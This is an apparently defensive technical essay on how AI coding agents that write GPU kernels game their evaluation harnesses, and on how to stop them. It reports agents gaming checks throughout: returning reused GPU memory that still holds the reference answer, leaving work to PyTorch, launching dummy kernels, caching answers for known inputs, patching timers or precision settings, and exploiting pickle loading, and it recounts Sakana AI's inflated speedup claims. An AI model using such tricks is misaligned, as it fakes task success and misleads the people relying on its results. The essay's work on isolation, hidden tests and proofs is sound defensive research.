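One way to pass without doing the work is to return the reference's own answer. When a program releases a tensor on the GPU, PyTorch keeps the memory and may reuse the same block for the next tensor of that size without clearing it. Suppose the harness runs the reference, copies the result elsewhere and releases the original. The candidate then allocates its output and receives the block that still holds the right answer. If it returns that tensor without writing anything, the output matches the reference exactly. Scaling Intelligence Lab lists this among the common hacks on KernelBench. A kernel that accidentally leaves the end of each row unwritten can pass in the same way.

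The harness can prevent this by keeping the reference's output allocated until the comparison is over, so that the candidate cannot receive the same block of memory. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, a study of agents that revise CUDA kernels over many rounds. A warm-up run of the reference can leave another copy of the output in memory, so the harness should also overwrite such blocks with NaN. Any position the candidate fails to write then shows up as NaN.

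Other candidates call the library operation they should replace, so the output is correct but the agent has written no new kernel. A harness can search the source for such calls, but this is easy to get around. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model copied the PyTorch reference, placed it inside error-handling code, or made its own class inherit the reference's method. Inheritance leaves no library call in the candidate's own source for a search to find. A record of the kernels the GPU executed is better evidence than a source search.

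Some generated programs contain a kernel but never call it, which passes a check that only looks for a kernel in the source. Liu and colleagues record every launch of a Triton kernel and reject a candidate that launches none. They run each candidate in both training and evaluation mode, because one generated program skipped the real computation in training mode, which is PyTorch's default. A dummy kernel that copies some data while PyTorch does the real work would still pass the launch check. Measuring the generated kernels' share of total GPU time helps catch this. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model had replaced only a trivial sum, and its kernel took far less than 1% of the GPU time, compared with 86% for the generated kernels in a better example.

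A kernel can also store an answer and return it whenever the same input appears again. Tam and colleagues allow kernels to specialise for the declared shapes, number formats and GPU, but not for particular input values, weights, memory addresses, call counts or random seeds. A kernel could use any of the forbidden items as a trigger for returning a stored answer. To detect this, the harness can write new values into the same input tensor between calls, so that the address stays the same but the correct answer changes. It should also compare the outputs of the timed calls, because a kernel could compute correctly during the correctness test and skip the work during the timed calls.

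The last shortcut changes the harness. A candidate is usually Python code, and if it runs in the same process as the harness, it can replace the comparison function, the timer or the tolerance. It can also change settings that apply to the whole process. If it switches on TF32 before the reference runs, the reference loses precision too, and a low-precision candidate may then match it. Changes to these settings can also slow the reference down, which makes the candidate look faster. Tam and colleagues report that candidates attempted such changes. Their harness records the settings, restores them before it times the reference, and rejects candidates that change prohibited ones.

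### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. This agent system translated PyTorch operations into CUDA kernels and improved them by evolutionary search. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch for common operations and published an archive of the kernels.

Outside users ran some of Sakana AI's kernels within days, and one found that a kernel with a very large advertised speedup was about three times slower than PyTorch. Sakana AI then published a correction explaining that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, closed many of the loopholes and said it would revise its paper and results.

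The speedups should have raised suspicion earlier, but publishing the kernels let outsiders run the code and find the fault.

In September 2025, Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI published robust-kbench, a benchmark designed after they concluded that existing ones had loopholes and too little variety in their tests. It tests kernels under varied conditions and covers backward passes, which compute gradients, as well as forward ones. The accompanying agent system uses language models to filter out faulty kernels. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) groups robust-kbench with defences that protect the verification code, diversify the inputs and make timing more reliable. Such defences close known loopholes and catch more wrong kernels, but an agent could still find new loopholes.

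### What training runs met

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because a hack that earns a reward becomes more likely in later attempts. Baronio and colleagues used it to train Kevin, a model that writes CUDA kernels. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speedup, and a wrong one scored zero. In single-turn runs, they drew 16 attempts per task. They subtracted the mean score from each attempt's score and divided by the standard deviation to determine how strongly training pushed the model towards or away from that attempt.

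Suppose 15 of 16 attempts fail and score 0, and the other copies the reference. The copy runs at PyTorch's speed and scores 1.3. The 16 scores have a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.31, so the copy's normalised score is about 3.9. If eight attempts were honest kernels that each scored 1.3 and the other eight failed, each honest kernel would have a normalised score of 1. Training therefore reinforces a hack on a task that is too hard for the model almost four times as strongly as an honest success on a task of medium difficulty.

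Baronio and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model frequently hacked the reward, so they switched to a 32-billion-parameter model that could solve enough tasks legitimately. The larger model still took a milder shortcut. On tasks that combine several operations, it wrote kernels for the simple ones, such as ReLU, and left the computationally heavy convolution to PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators.

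*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such rules change a model's apparent ability. Its verifier checks that the code calls a Triton kernel and does not rely on PyTorch for the main computation. A language model then judges whether the kernel does what the task asks. The table gives the share of KernelBench tasks for which a model produced at least one correct kernel in ten attempts, first when only outputs were compared and then with the extra checks.

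| Model | Level 1, outputs only | Level 1, extra checks | Level 2, outputs only | Level 2, extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton, trained to write Triton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 73% | 63% | 65% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% | 69% | 79% | 14% |
| TritonRL, first trained on DeepSeek-R1's kernels | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |

AutoTriton's 94% on level 2 falls almost to zero under the extra checks. Woo and colleagues' own model loses only three points on single operations, the result they stress, but it drops from 77% to 23% on level 2. Training with the checks therefore did not stop it from relying on PyTorch for harder tasks. General-purpose models also relied on PyTorch without any training on kernels, which suggests that reinforcement learning is not the only cause.

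The low figures partly reflect a strict contract. A program that fuses everything except a convolution, and leaves that to NVIDIA's library, may be useful and legitimate, but Baronio and colleagues would score it zero. Liu and colleagues cite one such program, the one with the 86% share of GPU time, as good optimisation, and note that the convolutions in these libraries are very hard to beat. The contract has to specify which library calls it permits, because otherwise the same code can be counted as a success or as a hack.

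Liu and colleagues also trained a model with and without the check on launched kernels, then used the check to evaluate both versions. Without the check in training, the share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch stopped rising after about 50 steps. With it, the share kept rising for much longer. In the final model's training run, the share of hacked kernels on level 2 fell from about 20% to about 3%. That figure includes only hacks the check can detect, so some of the remaining kernels may be dummy kernels.

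One training method discourages trivial kernels through the reward instead of a rule forbidding them. It adds the generated kernels' share of GPU time to the reward and discards most samples in which that share is small. This raised the proportion of kernels that beat PyTorch by at least 20%, which had stopped improving under the original reward.

### Public competitions

GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers, runs open kernel competitions in which people and coding agents submit code to a system called KernelBot. The evaluation code is public, so contestants can study it for weaknesses. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues) describes exploits that included manipulating the timer and producing scores that no hardware could reach.

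KernelGuard (2026) defends against these tricks in three layers. First, rules written by experts search the source code for known tricks. Second, a test compares the kernel's measured time with the physical minimum. Third, a language model with access to tools looks for new tricks, and the team turns its high-confidence findings into more rules, which take little compute to run and are easy to inspect by hand.

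Scaling Intelligence Lab explains how to calculate such a minimum. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion bf16 operations per second, so the multiplication takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the matrices to and from memory takes at least 0.03 milliseconds. A kernel that finishes in less than 0.14 milliseconds cannot have done all the operations. Timing a kernel can therefore catch a hack without a reference or a tolerance, but it misses any hack that takes at least the minimum time.

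Over 32 days, three competitions for AMD hardware received 182,798 submissions. Before the organisers introduced KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were. This is good evidence that the layers worked on real contestants, but it compares two periods rather than two groups, and contestants may have changed their behaviour for other reasons. The rates also leave out hacks nobody recognised.

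### What "read-only" has to cover

Making the reference file read-only protects only one of the things that determine the verdict.

| Part of the contract | What an agent could gain | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Reference source | A reference that agrees with a wrong kernel | The harness loads its own copy and checks the file's hash |
| Test files | Fewer or weaker tests | The harness loads its own copies |
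| Tolerances | A pass for any kernel | Only the process that compares the outputs reads them |
| Seeds | Stored answers for known inputs | The harness draws them after the agent submits its code |
| Global precision settings | A less accurate or slower reference | The reference runs in its own process with explicit settings |
| Reference output in memory | The right answer itself | A separate process holds it until the comparison ends |
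| The process that issues the verdict | A pass without any comparison | The agent's code never runs there |

These protections do not stop an agent from running its own tests. In Martínez and Sorensen's project, agents wrote their own test drivers and hand-tuned the tolerances in them. A coding agent needs quick tests while it works, so this can be harmless as long as only the results from the owner's harness count.

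#### Separate processes

A kernel check has to run the agent's code, but it can limit what that code can access by dividing the work among three processes. The agent writes its kernel in the first and hands over only the source. The second is a fresh process that compiles the source, runs it on the inputs it receives and returns the outputs. The third generates the inputs, runs the reference, compares the outputs and records the verdict. The second process never receives the reference's output, the tolerance or permission to write to the results.

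The second process should run as an unprivileged user, which cannot change system files or read the harness's files. Each candidate should get a new process, so that changed settings and stored answers disappear when the process ends. Liu and colleagues also start a new process for every evaluation, but they do it because faulty kernels often cause GPU errors that would spoil later tests. A new process does not protect the reference if the candidate and the reference both run inside it.

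Moving outputs between processes adds little time. KernelBench's softmax task returns about 6.4 gigabytes in fp32, which takes around a quarter of a second to move at 25 gigabytes per second. That delay is acceptable for a harness that runs a handful of tests per candidate.

The third process must also treat the returned data as untrusted. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward hacking in general agent benchmarks, found verifiers that loaded the agent's result with Python's `pickle` format, which can run code as it loads. This gave the agent's code control inside the verifier. A kernel's output should therefore arrive as plain numbers of a declared shape and format.

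#### Hidden cases

The agent may read the contract without knowing every test input in advance. The contract can list the kinds of input, such as rows of 1,025 entries, large offsets and NaN at random positions, while the harness chooses the actual numbers after submission. The agent then knows enough to write a correct kernel but has no precomputed answers to store. The harness reveals the seed only when it reports a failure, and it uses new seeds for the next submission.

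#### Source inspection

Source inspection catches violations that do not affect the output. Tam and colleagues examine the structure of the Python code before compiling it and reject any candidate that contains no CUDA kernel or leaves every operation to a library. They also reject code that patches the timer, the reference or the evaluation code, overwrites its inputs, starts background threads or processes, or moves timed work to a GPU queue that the timer does not wait for. Inspection works best alongside isolation, which still protects the verdict when a new trick gets past the rules.

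Telling agents the rules helps honest agents but doesn't enforce them. Tam and colleagues include integrity rules in their prompts but do not count them as a safeguard. Even an agent that tries to comply can lose track of a rule. In one of their runs, software that condensed the agent's notes merged a warning that the task required fp32 with another note, leaving an unfilled placeholder where the precision should have been. The harness should therefore send the contract with every attempt rather than rely on the agent's memory.

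### How much isolation prevents

Zheng and colleagues examined which forms of isolation would have stopped real hacks. They selected 456 runs from more than 31,000 public runs on three agent benchmarks and had people label them. Of these, 314 contained reward hacking, in 419 separate episodes. This high share applies to the selected runs and is weak evidence about agents in general. For each episode, they worked out which of six isolation mechanisms would have made the hack impossible on its own.

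| Mechanism | Share of affected tasks whose routes it removes |
|---|---|
| A separate environment for the verifier | 82–95% for each of four kinds: reading protected information, changing trusted files, passing undeclared files to the verifier, and faking the source of the score |
| Verifier files hidden until the check | Most of what a separate environment achieves against reading protected information |
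| An unprivileged user for the agent | About half for reading protected information and for changing trusted files |
| Read-only task files | A third for changing trusted files |
| Restricted system calls | 2% |
| No network access | 2% |

Separating the verifier is clearly the best first step. Making files read-only helps much less on its own, because an agent can still alter the software that the verifier loads or use a service that has write permission. The study traces past routes without rerunning the agents, so it cannot show whether they would have found other routes once the first one closed. The figures for network access would probably be higher for tasks whose answers are easy to find online.

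In the typical hacked run, the agent first tried to hack the check about 60% of the way through, after doing legitimate work, so inspecting its environment at the start would not have caught the attempt.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) reran agents with stronger protection. The experiment gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The ordinary setup resembled common practice, with grading scripts and related data in the agent's workspace. The hardened setup restricted file access, protected the evaluation code, varied intermediate outputs and verified each step. Hacks fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs. Task success went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference well within chance, so the protection did not hinder honest work.

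All the measures together cut hacks by 88%, more than any single measure did. Protecting the evaluation code alone cut them by about 42%, and restricting file access alone by about 37%. The tasks did not involve kernels, and the models tested, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the strongest. But every model hacked more often on harder versions of the tasks, including models that had never hacked the standard ones, and this is likely to matter for kernels. A low rate of hacking on easy operations is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it has to write a difficult kernel.

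Zeng and colleagues had three recent models attack the verifiers of 53 KernelBench tasks. Moving the verifier and its timing to a separate process cut the attackers' success rate from 51–93% of attempts to 0–3%.

### What isolation cannot repair

The same attackers succeeded far more often when they could read the verifier's source, in 74% to 97% of attempts even with the verifier in a separate process. The separation meant they could no longer change the check, so they looked for wrong kernels that it would accept. An automated process that repeatedly attacked and repaired the verifiers lowered the attackers' success rates to between 44% and 81%, while honest attempts still succeeded at least 90% of the time.

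These attackers were told to cheat, so the rates show what is possible rather than what agents usually do. Hiding the check's source would lower the rates, but an agent that receives a verdict after every attempt can still learn much about the check by trial and error. It is safer to design a check that works even when the agent knows its rules.

Isolation keeps an agent from changing the criteria for passing, but it doesn't make weak criteria stricter. A softmax kernel that returns only zeros passes a check with a loose tolerance whether or not the check runs in a separate process. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, none of the six mechanisms helped when the verifier's criterion was too weak for the task. In one case, an agent passed an isolated proof checker by submitting a file that turned off part of the checking.

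None of the mechanisms helped when the verifier treated an error as a success. A kernel harness can easily have this fault. For example, if it rejects a candidate only when the largest numerical error is greater than the tolerance, a candidate that returns NaN will pass, because the largest error is then NaN and every such comparison with NaN is false. The harness should instead accept a candidate only if the largest error is at most the tolerance, after handling any NaN that the contract expects. Crashes, timeouts, missing files and wrongly shaped outputs should also count as failures unless the owner can trace them to the harness.

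### Honest kernels that look like hacks

Any rule against hacking can also reject an unusual but honest kernel. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix x by the transpose of a matrix W, then sums each row of the result. A kernel can get the same answer with far less work by first summing the rows of W into a single vector, then multiplying x by that vector. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in bf16, this version could finish in about 0.02 milliseconds on an H100, the time needed to read both matrices. The full matrix product takes at least 0.14 milliseconds, so a test based on the minimum time the hardware needs for the reference's steps would flag the honest kernel as impossibly fast.

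Tam and colleagues allow algebraic rewriting if it is exact for every valid input and weight, but forbid shortcuts that hold only for the tested inputs. They excluded eight tasks from their experiments because speed on them depends mainly on finding an algebraic simplification. A harness that keeps such tasks has to calculate the minimum runtime from the work the answer requires, not the work the reference does. That minimum is often hard to establish, so an implausible speed should lead to a review rather than an automatic rejection.

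Two measurements give a rough idea of how often accusations are wrong, though they measure different things. Thaman checked 50 runs that an automatic classifier had flagged and found that three (6%) were false alarms. Zheng and colleagues tested their system on 50 honest runs of tasks that offered a way to cheat. It accused the agent in three runs (6%), cleared it in 37 and could not decide on ten.

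Wrongly flagging honest kernels matters more as hacks become rare. Suppose a detector catches every hack and wrongly flags 1% of honest kernels. Among the 40,998 competition submissions after KernelGuard's introduction, it would flag all 152 hacks and about 408 honest entries, so nearly three quarters of the flagged entries would be honest. Such errors disqualify honest contestants in a competition, and in training they discourage unusual methods, which may include the fastest ones.

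The harness can reduce this harm by recording numerical correctness and rule violations separately, with the evidence for each. A kernel that computes the right answer but calls a forbidden library function can then still be used if the owner later permits the call. The evidence should come from the harness's own records, such as which kernels ran and which files changed. When Zheng and colleagues gave a language model only the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome, its judgements were 36% accurate. Their own method, which used records from the evaluation system, was 96% accurate in the cases it decided.

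New rules need to be tested on legitimate kernels as well as on hacks. Zeng and colleagues put each automated repair through three checks: a review of the change, a replay of known legitimate solutions and a fresh honest attempt at the task. With all three checks, the success rate of honest attempts on general terminal tasks was 91%. It fell to 71% without any of them and to 88% without the replay alone. For a kernel harness, the legitimate test set should include kernels that a rule is likely to wrongly reject, such as those that use an exact algebraic shortcut, support only the declared shape or leave a permitted convolution to the library.

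## When has a kernel been tested enough?

Testing always stops before it has covered every input. In a kernel project, the harness has to stop testing each candidate, the agent has to stop searching for a faster one, and the owner has to decide when a verdict is final. KernelBench sets a rule only for the harness, which stops once the candidate's output has matched the reference's five times in a row.

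### How many trials one candidate needs

Suppose a fault shows up on a fraction p of the inputs that a generator produces. Each independent trial misses it with probability 1 − p, so the chance that it survives n trials is

(1 − p)^n.

A fault that affects 10% of inputs survives five trials 59% of the time.

The same formula shows how high the failure rate p could plausibly be after n trials without a failure. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true failure rate were higher than this, all n trials would pass less than 5% of the time. For large n, this limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

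| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to speed up CUDA code and counted a kernel as correct only if it matched the reference on 1,000 random inputs. They report that the usual five inputs were insufficient, but give no figures. In the experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, raising the number of inputs from five to 100 changed no verdict. But only 69 of their 100 kernels ran and returned outputs of the right shape. By the same formula, up to 4% of kernels could have an intermittent fault even though none was found among those 69. At that rate, an agent that tries hundreds of kernels would regularly encounter such faults.

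The failure rate p also depends on the tolerance. For one of Sarkar's faulty softmax kernels, calibrating the tolerance raised the share of rejected runs from 28% to 66%, which cut the kernel's chance of passing all five independent trials from 19% to 0.5%.

More trials also give a correct kernel more chances to fail, so the owner has to choose the number of trials and the tolerance together. With Sarkar's calibrated tolerances, about 1% of correct runs failed. If those false alarms were spread evenly, about two thirds of correct kernels would fail at least one of 100 trials. At numoracle's accepted risk of one false alarm per million calls, even 1,000 trials would wrongly reject a correct kernel about 0.1% of the time.

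### What more draws cannot cover

The formula applies only to inputs from the generator used in the trials. Martínez and Sorensen point out that KernelBench's first task, multiplying square matrices, tests only matrices of size 4,096. A thousand trials without a failure put a tight upper limit on the failure rate for random matrices of that size, but the failure rate for size 4,097 could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

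Random tests can also miss faults that depend on rare values. Suppose a kernel goes wrong only when one particular entry holds one particular fp32 value. Even if the input generator chose evenly among all 2^32 bit patterns, 1,000 trials would have only about a one in 4.3 million chance of hitting that value. If the value lies outside the generator's range, no number of trials will find the fault.

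A fixed number of trials is therefore better spread over many kinds of input. The softmax contract specifies 20 normal draws at each of 12 shapes. If all 240 pass, the average failure rate over those shapes is probably below 1.2%, though the rate at any single shape could be as high as 14%. Spending all 240 draws on one shape would give a tighter limit on that shape's failure rate but no evidence about the other 11. Many shape faults make the kernel fail on almost every input of the affected shape, so a few draws per shape are enough to find them.

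Reading the code can suggest inputs that random draws would never produce. *Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had 28 models port 30 standard numerical programs from C to CUDA. A language model then read the source of each solution that passed a fixed check and listed suspected bugs, and a separate agent tried to reproduce each bug by running the unmodified code on permitted inputs. The model listed 77 suspected bugs across 67 solutions, and the agent reproduced 56 of the bugs. *Omokage* reversed the verdict on 28 solutions. Half of these returned wrong outputs, such as one that stopped short on a 2,000 × 1,501 problem, and the rest crashed, hung or launched no threads.

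One solution, by Claude Opus 5.5, hung at its 2.5-millionth call. This fault depends on how many times the program has called the kernel, so new input values would not expose it any sooner. At 0.1 milliseconds per call, a test would reach it in about four minutes, which is a reasonable test length for a kernel that will run for days.

This method finds only the bugs that the reader suspects, so it can only supplement random trials. The requirement to reproduce each bug matters because 21 of the 77 claims did not lead to a reproduced failure.

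### When agents stop searching

Most kernel agents work to a fixed budget. Tam and colleagues allowed 50 iterations per KernelBench problem in their main experiments and 100 in a comparison of complete systems. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) allowed 40 attempts. *KernelBrain* (2026) sets a time limit of up to 30 minutes per benchmark. *AutoKernel* moves on to another kernel after two hours, after undoing five changes in a row, or once the kernel reaches 90% of peak performance or twice its original speed.

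Long searches bring diminishing returns. In Tam and colleagues' main experiments, the average speedup over PyTorch rose by 65.2% in the first half of the iterations and by 7.4% in the second.

Hari and colleagues tested two rules for stopping the search early, which both apply only once the best kernel beats PyTorch. One stops the search when that kernel comes within a set margin of the hardware's limit, and the other when a set number of attempts have brought no improvement. They replayed finished runs to see what each rule would have saved. For GPT-5.2 with their full toolset, combining a 25% margin with a limit of 16 attempts without improvement would have saved 33% of the tokens and kept 96% of the speedup.

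In live use, the margin rule can end the search on a fake result, because a kernel that skips its work can come close to the hardware limit immediately. Hari and colleagues had removed such kernels before their replay. A live system would have to verify the kernel before letting the rule end the search.

Agents are bad at deciding when to stop. Zhang and colleagues set no budget and judged only six of 840 stops justified. The large Claude models mostly continued without gain, while OpenAI's models and the two strongest Gemini models mostly stopped without a reason.

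#### Selection over many candidates

These rules are about cost and speed, but a longer search is also more likely to accept a wrong kernel. In the earlier example, each wrong candidate had an independent 1% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of m wrong candidates passes is 1 − 0.99^m. This gives the 87% for 200 candidates, and 33% for 40.

The risk that at least one of 200 wrong candidates passes stays below 5% if each has at most about a one in 3,900 chance of passing. If every wrong candidate fails at least 30% of trials, nine trials are enough to keep the risk below 5% for a single candidate, and only 24 are needed for 200 candidates. Selection will still favour faults that the trials can never trigger, however many trials the harness runs.

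The candidates in a real search are not independent. Hari and colleagues observed that once an agent had found an exploit, its later attempts tended to keep it. They also found that including exploits and kernels that only called PyTorch raised one GPT-5.2 agent's average speedup from 2.85 to 5.34.

### When the agent learns from the test

The 87% figure doesn't account for the agent learning from its failures, and what it learns may apply only to the test cases. Suppose the harness reports that the last column is wrong for an input with 1,025 columns. The agent may fix how the kernel handles partly filled blocks, or it may add a special case for 1,025 columns. Both versions pass when the harness reruns that case.

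This problem also occurs in machine learning. Researchers usually set aside a *holdout*, data they use only to measure how well a finished model performs. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the measurement is valid only if the model does not depend on the holdout. If researchers adjust the model after every score, they gradually fit it to the holdout, and the score overstates how well the model performs.

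One of their theorems limits how much feedback can raise the chance that the tests mislead us. Suppose a randomly drawn test set has at most a β chance of misleading us about any one candidate chosen in advance, and the feedback so far could have taken K different forms. The agent's next candidate depends on which form occurred, so there are at most K possible candidates. Adding up their risks gives at most a K · β chance of being misled.

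The table applies this to 40 attempts, again assuming that every wrong candidate fails at least 30% of fresh trials. The last column gives the number of hidden trials that keeps the risk of accepting any wrong candidate below 5%.

| Test cases and feedback | Candidates to allow for | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| New cases for every attempt | 40 | 19 |
| Same cases, pass or fail, search ends at the first pass | 40 | 19 |
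| Same cases, pass or fail, search continues after a pass | about 10^12 | 87 |
| Same cases, a 32-bit error value after each attempt | about 10^376 | about 2,400 |

These are worst-case figures, and a real agent would exploit the feedback much less efficiently, but they show why it is safer for the checker to give short answers. With pass-or-fail feedback, each additional submission doubles the number of possible candidates, which two more trials can offset. A detailed error report allows many more candidates, so offsetting it takes far more trials.

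Competition organisers face the same problem. Blum and Hardt (2015) report in *The Ladder* that Kaggle limits how often people can submit and how many digits of the score they see, but show that the possible error of such a leaderboard still grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Their alternative announces a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The error then grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) finds that even the best scores reveal too much when the test set is small, and proposes adding randomness to them. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) restricts feedback further, to yes-or-no answers.

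A kernel harness has an advantage over these competitions because it can easily generate new test cases. Using a fresh seed for every submission prevents the agent from benefiting from what it learned about old random values. But fresh seeds do not change the shapes, the distributions or the tolerance, so the agent can still exploit any weakness common to all the generated inputs. For example, a softmax kernel that returns all zeros passes KernelBench's check with every seed.

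Fresh seeds also let an agent resubmit an unreliable kernel until it passes. A kernel that fails 30% of trials passes five in a row 17% of the time. If the agent submits it ten times, it has an 84% chance of passing at least once. A failure should therefore count permanently against that source code. Since an agent can get around this rule with a trivial edit, the harness also needs a cap on submissions.

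None of this restricts the agent's own tests during development. Dwork and colleagues likewise let analysts use the training data freely and restrict only access to the holdout.

### Retesting the winner

A search that produces many candidates ends with one winner, which the owner can test much more thoroughly than the rest. Selection does not bias this retest if the agent has received no feedback from it. In the example with 200 wrong candidates, there is an 87% chance that at least one passes the first check. If a wrong winner has an independent 1% chance of passing the retest, the overall risk of accepting a wrong kernel falls below 1%.

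A second check helps only if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. In September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues re-verified every claimed speedup in an isolated process, replacing the original check with their scale-independent measures. They also tested known properties of the outputs and timed each kernel again. Twenty-two of GPT-5.6's kernels passed every test, with a median speedup of 1.235. The faulty softmax kernels in their study would probably have passed KernelBench's check again if it had only been repeated with new seeds.

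Three claimed speedups disappeared when the timing was repeated. Choosing the fastest of many noisy measurements is also a form of selection, because that measurement is likely to be partly luck. But a retest can also be wrong. An early version of the timing code left the GPU idle between trials, which lowered its clock speed and led to the retraction of a genuine speedup. A retest should therefore include a kernel whose result is already known.

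#### Speeds beyond the hardware's limit

The retest should also compare the winner's time with the hardware's limit, the least time the task could take. For the bf16 matrix product in the earlier example, the limit was about 0.14 milliseconds on an H100. If PyTorch took 0.2 milliseconds, no kernel that does all the operations could be more than about 1.4 times as fast. The Scaling Intelligence Lab points out that even a time very close to the limit should be checked, because most good kernels do not reach it. The lab recommends inspecting all high-scoring kernels by hand.

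Comparing a kernel's speed with the limit catches only extreme cases. Hari and colleagues flagged any kernel more than 10% faster than the limit, but they rarely found one because most exploits were not that fast. They relied on other checks for the rest.

A check for solutions that beat the calculated limit can also flag excellent work. In *Omokage*, Zhang and colleagues counted 103 passing solutions that beat the limit while keeping the original algorithm. Of these, 66 did part of the work in narrower number formats on faster units, while keeping the required accuracy. The other 37 kept data on the chip over several time steps, so they moved less of it than the calculation assumed. Gemini 4 Neon changed the algorithm of one program, replacing hundreds of repeated steps with a single equivalent one, and beat the limit by a factor of 201.

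An earlier round of the same study produced speeds 24 to 78 times the limit for a different reason. The task was to find shortest paths in a network, but the random test networks had so many zero-length links that every correct distance was zero. Four models wrote programs that exploited this. Speed alone could not distinguish these programs from legitimate ones, so someone had to read the code. The researchers then replaced the inputs with realistic ones and reran all the agents.

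### A rule to declare in advance

A team should write down its stopping rule before the search begins. Otherwise it will be tempted to run a few more tests when a promising kernel fails, and to stop early when one passes. The numbers below are examples for the softmax contract.

1. **Test run.** Each official test uses 20 fresh normal draws at each of the 12 shapes, plus the contract's other inputs. One failure rejects the candidate, and the same source code cannot be submitted again.
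2. **Search.** The agent has 40 official submissions and learns only whether each one passed, failed or was inconclusive. Its own tests are unlimited and do not count. The search ends early if 16 submissions in a row bring no faster passing kernel.
3. **Retest.** The fastest passing kernel faces new seeds, shapes that the search did not use, a second measure of error and a new timing. If it fails, the owner may retest the next fastest, up to three kernels in all. The agent does not see the results. If the team decides to resume the search with what it has learned, it must prepare a new retest.
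4. **Review.** If a kernel beats the hardware's limit, a person examines the code before the owner gives a verdict.
5. **Inconclusive results.** This outcome covers faults in the harness or hardware, inputs on which the checker cannot decide, and reviews that reach no conclusion. The harness may repeat an interrupted trial once, on the same input. A kernel whose result is still inconclusive is not accepted, but it does not count as wrong either.
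6. **Final verdict.** The verdict applies to one version of the contract. The owner reopens it if someone reproduces a failure on a permitted input, or if the contract or the software beneath the kernel changes.

The inconclusive outcome is useful in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that 30 of their sessions had run on a broken GPU, so they reran them on working hardware. Without an inconclusive category, a team would have to record such runs as agent failures or quietly discard them, and a team that is free to discard runs can easily drop inconvenient results.

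Following the rule takes little time for small kernels. At Shi's median of 21 milliseconds per check, 240 draws for each of 40 submissions take less than four minutes. At numoracle's accepted risk of a false failure per call, a correct kernel would fail one of its 240 draws by chance about once in 4,000 submissions.

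## Can a proof replace the tests?

Testing leaves most permitted inputs untried, however long it goes on. Martínez and Sorensen concluded in June 2026 that testing can never ensure that a kernel that passes a check does what the operation requires. They argue that every generated kernel should come with a formal proof that covers all permitted inputs. A program called a verifier checks the proof step by step.

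Some of Martínez and Sorensen's evidence supports only improving the tests. With better inputs and a derived tolerance, KernelBench would reject the faulty softmax kernels it accepted and accept the textbook kernel it rejected over its order of addition. Their case for proof is stronger when a kernel is designed to misbehave. Such a kernel could compute softmax correctly unless two particular entries hold two particular fp32 values, and then return anything. Random trials would almost never trigger it. Martínez and Sorensen call such a kernel trivial to write, but they do not report finding one among generated kernels.

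### How Kuiper works

Their agents wrote kernels in Kuiper, a GPU programming language that Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues introduced in *Kuiper* (2026). Kuiper extends F*, a language whose types can express facts about values, such as the dimensions of a matrix. Each function's specification consists of a *precondition*, which must hold when the function starts, and a *postcondition*, which must hold when it ends. Once the verifier has confirmed that the code meets its specification, a translator converts the program to CUDA and removes the annotations, so they do not slow the kernel down.

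Martínez and Sorensen illustrate this with the simplest matrix product, first in CUDA. Each thread computes one entry of C, the product of an M × K matrix A and a K × N matrix B. The thread uses its number to find the entry's row and column, adds K products in a loop and stores the sum. The launch code starts M × N / 1,024 blocks of 1,024 threads each.

This short program relies on several assumptions that are not in the code. All three matrices must already be in GPU memory, stored row by row without gaps, and M × N must be a multiple of 1,024. If C is 30 × 50, it has 1,500 entries, but whole-number division gives only one block, so the last 476 entries are never written. The CUDA compiler reports no problem.

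The Kuiper version contains the same loop, but the verifier also checks four things:

1. **Permissions.** Each thread may read A and B and has sole ownership of one entry of C. Two threads can't own the same entry, so they cannot overwrite each other's results.
2. **Loop invariant.** After l passes, the running sum equals the sum of the first l products. This is true at the start, when both are zero, and each pass keeps it true.
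3. **Postcondition.** After K passes, the running sum is therefore the complete sum of products, which the thread stores in its entry of C.
4. **Whole kernel.** The entries that the threads own make up all of C, so the launch as a whole returns the matrix product.

A launch with too few threads fails the fourth check because no thread covers the last 476 entries. A hidden trigger fails the third check. The postcondition must hold for every input, so verification doesn't require finding the one that activates the trigger.

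The number format and the memory layout are parameters in this program, so one proof covers many versions of the kernel.

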